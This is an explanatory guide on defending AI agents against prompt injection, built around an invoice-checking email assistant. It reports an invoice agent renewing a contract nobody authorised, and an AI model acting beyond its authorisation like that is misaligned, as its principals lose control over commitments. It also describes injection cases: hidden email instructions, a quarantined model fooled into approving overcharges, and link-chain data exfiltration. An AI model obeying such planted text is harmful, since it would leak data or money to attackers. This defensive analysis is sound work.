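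Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. According to Parker, the agent also "will try to" pause before purchases, payments and messages. That wording suggests that this last check is less dependable than the fixed list. A developer who relies on approval for payments should have the harness enforce it, so that the model cannot skip it.

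### How CaMeL separates the plan from the email

In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and controls the tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind researchers and others, builds on this idea. The email assistant would work as follows:

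1. The privileged model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice and the contract, extracts both totals, compares them and sends the appropriate reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the invoice total, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a value. The hidden request may fool this model, but it can't call tools or change the program.
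4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Steps 4 and 5 are needed because a safe plan can still use unsafe values. The email can't add a step that fetches bank statements, but if the program took the reply address from the email, the thief could choose who receives the reply. The tags let the policy refuse any address that came from an untrusted source.

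### How FIDES follows labels

In FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so the system doesn't need a complete program at the start. The harness keeps labels on all the data as the agent runs.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which in the most useful version lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted. Only people who could read every part may read the result. Suppose the manager and the supplier may read the invoice email, and the manager and the accountant may read the bank statements. For a message based on both, the permitted readers are

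{manager, supplier} ∩ {manager, accountant} = {manager}

so the harness refuses to send it to the supplier.

Labels alone would make the assistant nearly useless. Once the planning model had read the untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the harness would refuse to send any reply. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email:

1. The mailbox search returns the email. Its text is less trusted than the conversation so far, so the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
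2. The planning model asks a quarantined model to extract what it needs. The answer also goes into a variable and keeps the email's label.
3. If the planning model must know something before it can continue, it can ask for a very limited answer, such as yes or no. The developer can write a policy that accepts this small risk, because one bit is too short to contain an instruction.
4. The planning model calls the send tool with a recipient and a variable that holds the message. The policy can require the recipient to come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the message.

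The invoice task shows the danger in step 3. If the planning model uses the quarantined model to check whether the invoice matches the contract, a dishonest supplier could send an email that gets the quarantined model to answer "yes". The assistant could then accept an overcharge without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the quarantined model's answers. Extracting the two totals and comparing them with ordinary code would be safer. The supplier could still state a false total, but it wouldn't match the contract.

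### What the designs guarantee

Unlike a classifier or a judging model, correct labels and policies guarantee that an untrusted email can't make the agent take a consequential action the policy forbids, however well the attacker writes it.

Costa and colleagues also prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the firm's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Then

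d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means "looks the same to an outsider". The tool calls therefore don't copy secrets into places that outsiders can see.

The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of tool calls. If the assistant replies "we'll pay today" only when there is enough money in the bank, the supplier learns something about the balance even though the assistant sent no figures. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding so many actions that Costa and colleagues consider it impractical.

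FIDES also assumes that the user's request, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the models are trustworthy. A malicious plug-in like the one in Han's tests would break that assumption. Someone also has to assign the labels, and if the developer marks all email from known suppliers as trusted, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts gets past the whole system.

The security test was fairly easy. Costa and colleagues used one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks rather than an attacker that adapted to FIDES. They also marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks could use, but a real developer wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues reduced to zero after examining them by hand. They excluded attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that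 the policy allowed, and changes to text that didn't affect the agent's actions. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker may still have achieved something the policy didn't cover.

### What they cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, which make the basic planner refuse much of its work. A developer deciding whether to add FIDES needs a comparison with an unprotected agent. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there is no attack, using GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

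| Environment | No protection | Basic planner with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Adding FIDES reduced the share of completed tasks by about 34 percentage points on average. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to accept given these figures. In the office environment, which is the closest to the email assistant, the agent failed about a fifth of the tasks it had completed without FIDES.

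Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables. A better model makes fewer of these, and FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks fail because the policy is working as intended. A user may ask the agent to read a bill and follow the instructions in it, but an attacker also wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in data. The right steps depend on the content of the data in 43.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of those in the office environment. FIDES therefore suits an assistant that checks invoices much better than one that pays any bill it receives.

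The evidence on how much CaMeL reduces task completion is mixed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But when Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models and no attack, the share of tasks completed ranged from under 30% to over 50%, depending on the model. They also tested an attacker that changed its approach after failing, and it succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases with every model. This is at least some outside evidence that CaMeL resists adaptive attacks.

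Both designs also need extra model calls, which take time and money.

### Does any product use them?

Developers can use FIDES now, but only as an experimental feature. Microsoft announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. The harness checks the labels before each tool call. If a call breaks a policy, the harness can block it or ask a person.

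In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts problem reports for a software project, and an attacker submits a report asking it to read a file of secrets and post the contents publicly. If the model obeys and reads the file, the harness then treats the conversation as private and blocks the public comment. The same settings would not stop a hijacked agent from posting a misleading comment that contained no private data. A developer who wants to prevent that has to write a stricter policy.

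The current version treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the mailbox search would get no protection from the supplier's email and might not notice. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted, which would be safer.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The checks cover only some of GitHub's tools. GitHub labels files and issues in private projects as trusted. This is convenient, but outside text that an employee pastes into a private project may also count as trusted.

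Microsoft has released both CaMeL and Willison's two-model design as experimental features, so SC Media's claim that no mainstream harness has adopted either is now too strong. Google says that CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, but the critic is a model that approves or rejects actions by judgement, so it doesn't give Chrome CaMeL's guarantee. Google Cloud nevertheless writes that the critic "instantly" vetoes the action if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Without published test results, developers shouldn't rely on that.

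Chrome also has firmer limits. Google's full design restricts which sites the agent can read and which it can act on, and ordinary code checks web addresses that the model generates. At launch, Google used a simpler version of the site limits, without a separate list of read-only sites.

### How the guardrails compare

Makers' claims about every kind of guardrail need independent testing, but the likely faults differ. An adaptive attacker is the best test of a classifier or a judge. For rules, permissions and sandboxes, the tester should mainly look for routes that the developer forgot to block.

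| Guardrail | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in blocked legitimate work | What an independent test should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Known and crude injections | Attacks that read like ordinary business text | High if it discards whole documents | Adaptive attacks, plus harmless emails that contain instructions |
| Second model that judges tool calls | Actions that clearly don't fit the request | Harmful actions that resemble the request | Moderate; 11.5% of tasks in Shaw's small test | Attacks on the judge itself, and its rate of wrong refusals |
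| Fixed rules on tools and arguments | Every call that breaks a rule | Harm through permitted values, such as the supplier's own address | Low for narrow tasks, higher for varied ones | Whether permitted calls can be combined to do harm |
| Least privilege | Any use of data or tools that the agent can't reach | Misuse of the access that remains | Low if permissions match the job | Whether the agent's real permissions match the intended ones |
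| Sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic | Access to other files and programs, and uploads to unknown addresses | Leaks through permitted channels such as email or chat | Low once the developer has listed the necessary connections | Escape routes, and permitted services that an attacker can also use |
| Approval by the user | Harmful actions that the user recognises | Small changes, and anything the user approves without reading | Delays rather than blocked tasks | Whether real users notice attacks after many harmless requests |
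| CaMeL or FIDES | Consequential actions that the policy forbids for untrusted data | Wrong labels, manipulated answers and actions the policy allows | High in older tests; about 34 percentage points for FIDES with GPT-4o | Labels, policies and completed tasks, with attacks designed for the system |

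## When should guardrails be added whatever the tests show?

If the email assistant resists every attack in 299 different scenarios, its testers can claim that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. The result still doesn't show how much a thief could take with an attack that nobody tried.

Permissions can limit that loss. If the assistant can pay out no more than $500 a day, a thief who takes complete control of the model can steal at most that amount each day, however new the attack is. The limit doesn't make a hijack less likely. A low attack success rate is therefore enough only if the firm could tolerate a successful attack.

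OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. The developer needs to limit this effect. The guide warns that requiring approval for outgoing messages may not be enough, because an agent that has already read sensitive records might disclose them by another permitted route.

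One of its examples involves no attacker. An invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that invoices can still be processed. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. A rule that sends new commitments to a person for approval would stop the agent from renewing on its own.

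### The lethal trifecta

A developer can spot some dangerous combinations of agent capabilities before running any test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, whoever writes the untrusted content may be able to steal the data. Willison recommends removing at least one.

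This works well against the thief who wants the firm's bank statements. The email assistant can open private files, read outsiders' emails and send replies, so it has all three abilities. If the developer removes the send tool and every other way for data to leave, the bank statements stay inside the firm even when the model follows the thief's instructions.

Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI restricts it in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting it began rolling out in June 2026. The setting uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests, but hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the setting but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. His inference seems fair, since OpenAI's security chief recommended the mode for people at elevated risk and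 acknowledged that it makes the product less useful.

The ways data can leave an agent can be hard to find. Anthropic had limited the web addresses that Claude's page-reading tool could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already read. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had used a series of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. A developer who believes an agent lacks one part of the trifecta should therefore have someone try to prove otherwise.

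The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that steal no data. If the assistant can pay invoices, a supplier might get it to overpay without learning any secret. Willison (2025) acknowledges this in *New prompt injection papers* and so prefers a broader rule from Meta.

### Meta's Rule of Two

According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

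- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. This applies to the assistant that pays invoices, because it reads outsiders' emails, has access to the firm's bank account and can move money out of it.

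Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like this one and suggests three ways to make it comply. The agent could read email only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Lists of trusted senders and recipients wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over the roofing supplier's account, and an assistant without private data couldn't compare the invoice with the contract, so the remaining option is for the manager to check each draft.

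The rule also fails to prevent some harm. An agent might read public comments and update the firm's website without access to private data. It has only two of the three properties, but a hostile comment could still get it to publish a false notice. Willison pointed out that Meta's diagram wrongly marked this combination as "safe", and Meta has since corrected it. A developer could make the rule cover this case by counting the website as a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would count as sensitive.

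Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes. The rule also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could research something on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. This would stop it from leaking the files, but any hostile text it had read online would still be in its context and could affect what the agent does with the files.

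David C recommends a stricter principle, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The website agent could then do only what an anonymous commenter may do, which closes the gap in Meta's rule. But the principle would also severely limit what agents can do. After reading the supplier's email, the assistant could no longer open the contract, because the supplier isn't allowed to.

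### What governments and providers advise

David C tells organisations to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He notes that OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications that use these models. OpenAI's guide refers readers to OWASP's newer list for agents and to its entry on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

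In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary advises organisations to introduce agents step by step and limit them to low-risk tasks. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, the guidance says, organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*). The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work. For instance, ordinary software could compare two invoice totals without the risk of following instructions in an email.

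Britain's NCSC recommended "tightly bounded pilots" with clearly defined tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August it published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody sanctioned, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. The NCSC advised organisations to find out first which safeguards the model already has, then add others wherever the consequences of failure would be more than they can accept, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It wants a sandbox around every agent regardless of those consequences, and someone able to stop an agent immediately.

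Providers give similar advice. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It says a second model can help by flagging doubtful actions, but recommends a firmer control for actions that must never happen automatically. It also recommends enforcing each limit as close as possible to where the damage could occur. For example, the payment system itself should refuse an excessive payment.

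Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and Google DeepMind's researchers concluded from their own attacks that developers shouldn't rely only on hardening the model. Anthropic is more confident about automated checks. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, instead of the user, would approve most of its coding agent's actions on several subscription plans. But the company says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

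Providers have some interest in giving this advice, because it moves responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's guide states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and a provider that has recommended external limits is in a better position when a customer ignores them. But the government agencies, which don't sell models, recommend much the same limits.

### How many hijacks to expect

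A rough calculation shows how a low success rate can still lead to regular losses. Suppose the email assistant reads 10,000 emails a month, 0.1% of them are hostile, and 2.87% of the hostile ones succeed. All three numbers are assumptions. The last is a little below the 3.70% of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. The expected number of hijacks is

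10,000 × 0.001 × 0.0287 ≈ 0.29 a month

or about 3.4 a year. The share of hostile emails is the hardest number to estimate, and it would probably rise if such attacks began to pay. The chances in the last column assume that each hostile email succeeds or fails independently.

| Share of emails that are hostile | Hostile emails a month | Expected hijacks a year | Chance of at least one hijack in a year |
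|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1% | 100 | 34 | Almost 100% |

An attacker who can tell which emails worked will succeed more often than this. Suppose one person sends all ten hostile emails a month and tries new texts until one works, which takes about 35 emails on average. The attacker then sends only that text. If it works half the time, roughly as in Gray Swan's replays against the stronger models, the attacker will hijack the assistant about 44 times in the first year instead of 3.4. The firm could avoid most of these hijacks by noticing the first one. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks before one works.

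The damage from a hijack depends on what the assistant can do. A read-only version can only show the manager a summary, so a hijack might produce a misleading summary that costs $200 in staff time to sort out. At 3.4 hijacks a year, the expected loss is about $690. If the same model can make payments and each hijack costs $20,000, the expected loss is about $69,000 a year at the same attack success rate.

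If the payment system caps the loss from each hijack at $500, the expected loss falls to about $1,700. To get the same result from a better model, the developer would need one that cut the attack success rate from 2.87% to about 0.07%. The cap is easier to get, and it would still limit the loss from each hijack if the attacker found a text that worked every time.

Expected losses are a poor guide when a single hijack could ruin the firm or expose every client's records. The firm can't spread such a loss over several years, so the chance of even one hijack matters more than the average loss. At the lowest hostile share in the table, the chance of at least one hijack is still 29% a year.

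### The case against automatic guardrails

Human approval is the easiest guardrail to criticise. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

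The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also benefits when its agent can work for longer without interruption. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

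This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a much weaker one against asking them to approve a few important actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although they may often reject a plan because they dislike it, not because they think it dangerous. Permissions and spending caps avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

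Interruptions also slow work down. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic adds that auto mode users in its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, though these users had chosen the mode and may have been more productive anyway. Too many obstacles can also reduce security. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult push people towards tools with less oversight. Developers can limit these problems by allowing minor, reversible actions and applying strict rules only to the others.

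Guardrails can also create false confidence. Willison describes how Salesforce's agent platform allowed images only from approved web addresses, but one of those addresses had expired, so security researchers registered it and used it to collect customers' data. Classifiers can also give false confidence because they miss some attacks. The classifier in auto mode missed 12% of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened auto mode. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. That standard is right if the filter is the only protection for a firm's bank account, but too strict if the filter protects a calendar that anyone can correct.

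Models are improving, so guardrails that make sense now may soon be a waste of effort. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without safeguards, Anthropic's latest models let through 0.09% of attacks on average. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, but the attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, so by the formula for zero successes, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

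Even if the 0.09% attack success rate held for the email assistant, ten hostile emails a month would give about a 10% chance of a hijack each year. A firm could accept that risk if a hijack only led to wrong calendar entries, but could hardly accept it if a hijack could empty a bank account. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package when installing it looks like a normal part of the work.

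Better models are still a good reason to relax some guardrails. A developer can start by allowing the agent small, reversible actions, watch how it behaves in use, and then decide whether to give it more freedom.

### Where guardrails are required

In the table below, "required" means that the developer should add the guardrail even if every test result is perfect. Input is untrusted if an outsider can write any part of it, so email from a known supplier is untrusted. Damage is reversible only if the firm would notice it in time and could repair it cheaply. A leak of confidential data is never reversible. The table is more lenient than the NCSC's advice, which is to sandbox every agent.

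The email assistant belongs in the second-to-last row because it reads outsiders' emails, opens private files and sends replies. If it can also make payments, the last row applies too.

| Untrusted input? | What the agent can reach or do | Worst likely damage | External guardrails | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Reads public information and answers only the user | Reversible | Unnecessary | Nothing beyond normal account security |
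| No | Reads private data or makes changes that the firm can undo | Reversible | Advisable | Least privilege and logs, in case the agent makes mistakes |
| No | Makes payments, deletes data permanently or signs contracts | Irreversible | Required | Fixed limits, and approval for anything above them |
| Yes | Reads public information and answers only the user | Reversible | Unnecessary | Nothing, if the user checks important claims |
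| Yes | Reads private data, with no known way to send it out | Reversible while no data can leave | Advisable | Blocked outgoing connections, and a search for hidden routes such as links and images |
| Yes | Makes changes that the firm can undo, without private data | Reversible | Advisable | Backups, and a limit on the number of changes |
| Yes | Reads private data and can send messages or open web addresses | Irreversible | Required | Access only to the files each task needs, and a block on outgoing data or approval of the actual message |
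| Yes | Makes payments, deletes data permanently or publishes under the firm's name | Irreversible | Required | Caps that the affected system enforces, and approval for anything above them |
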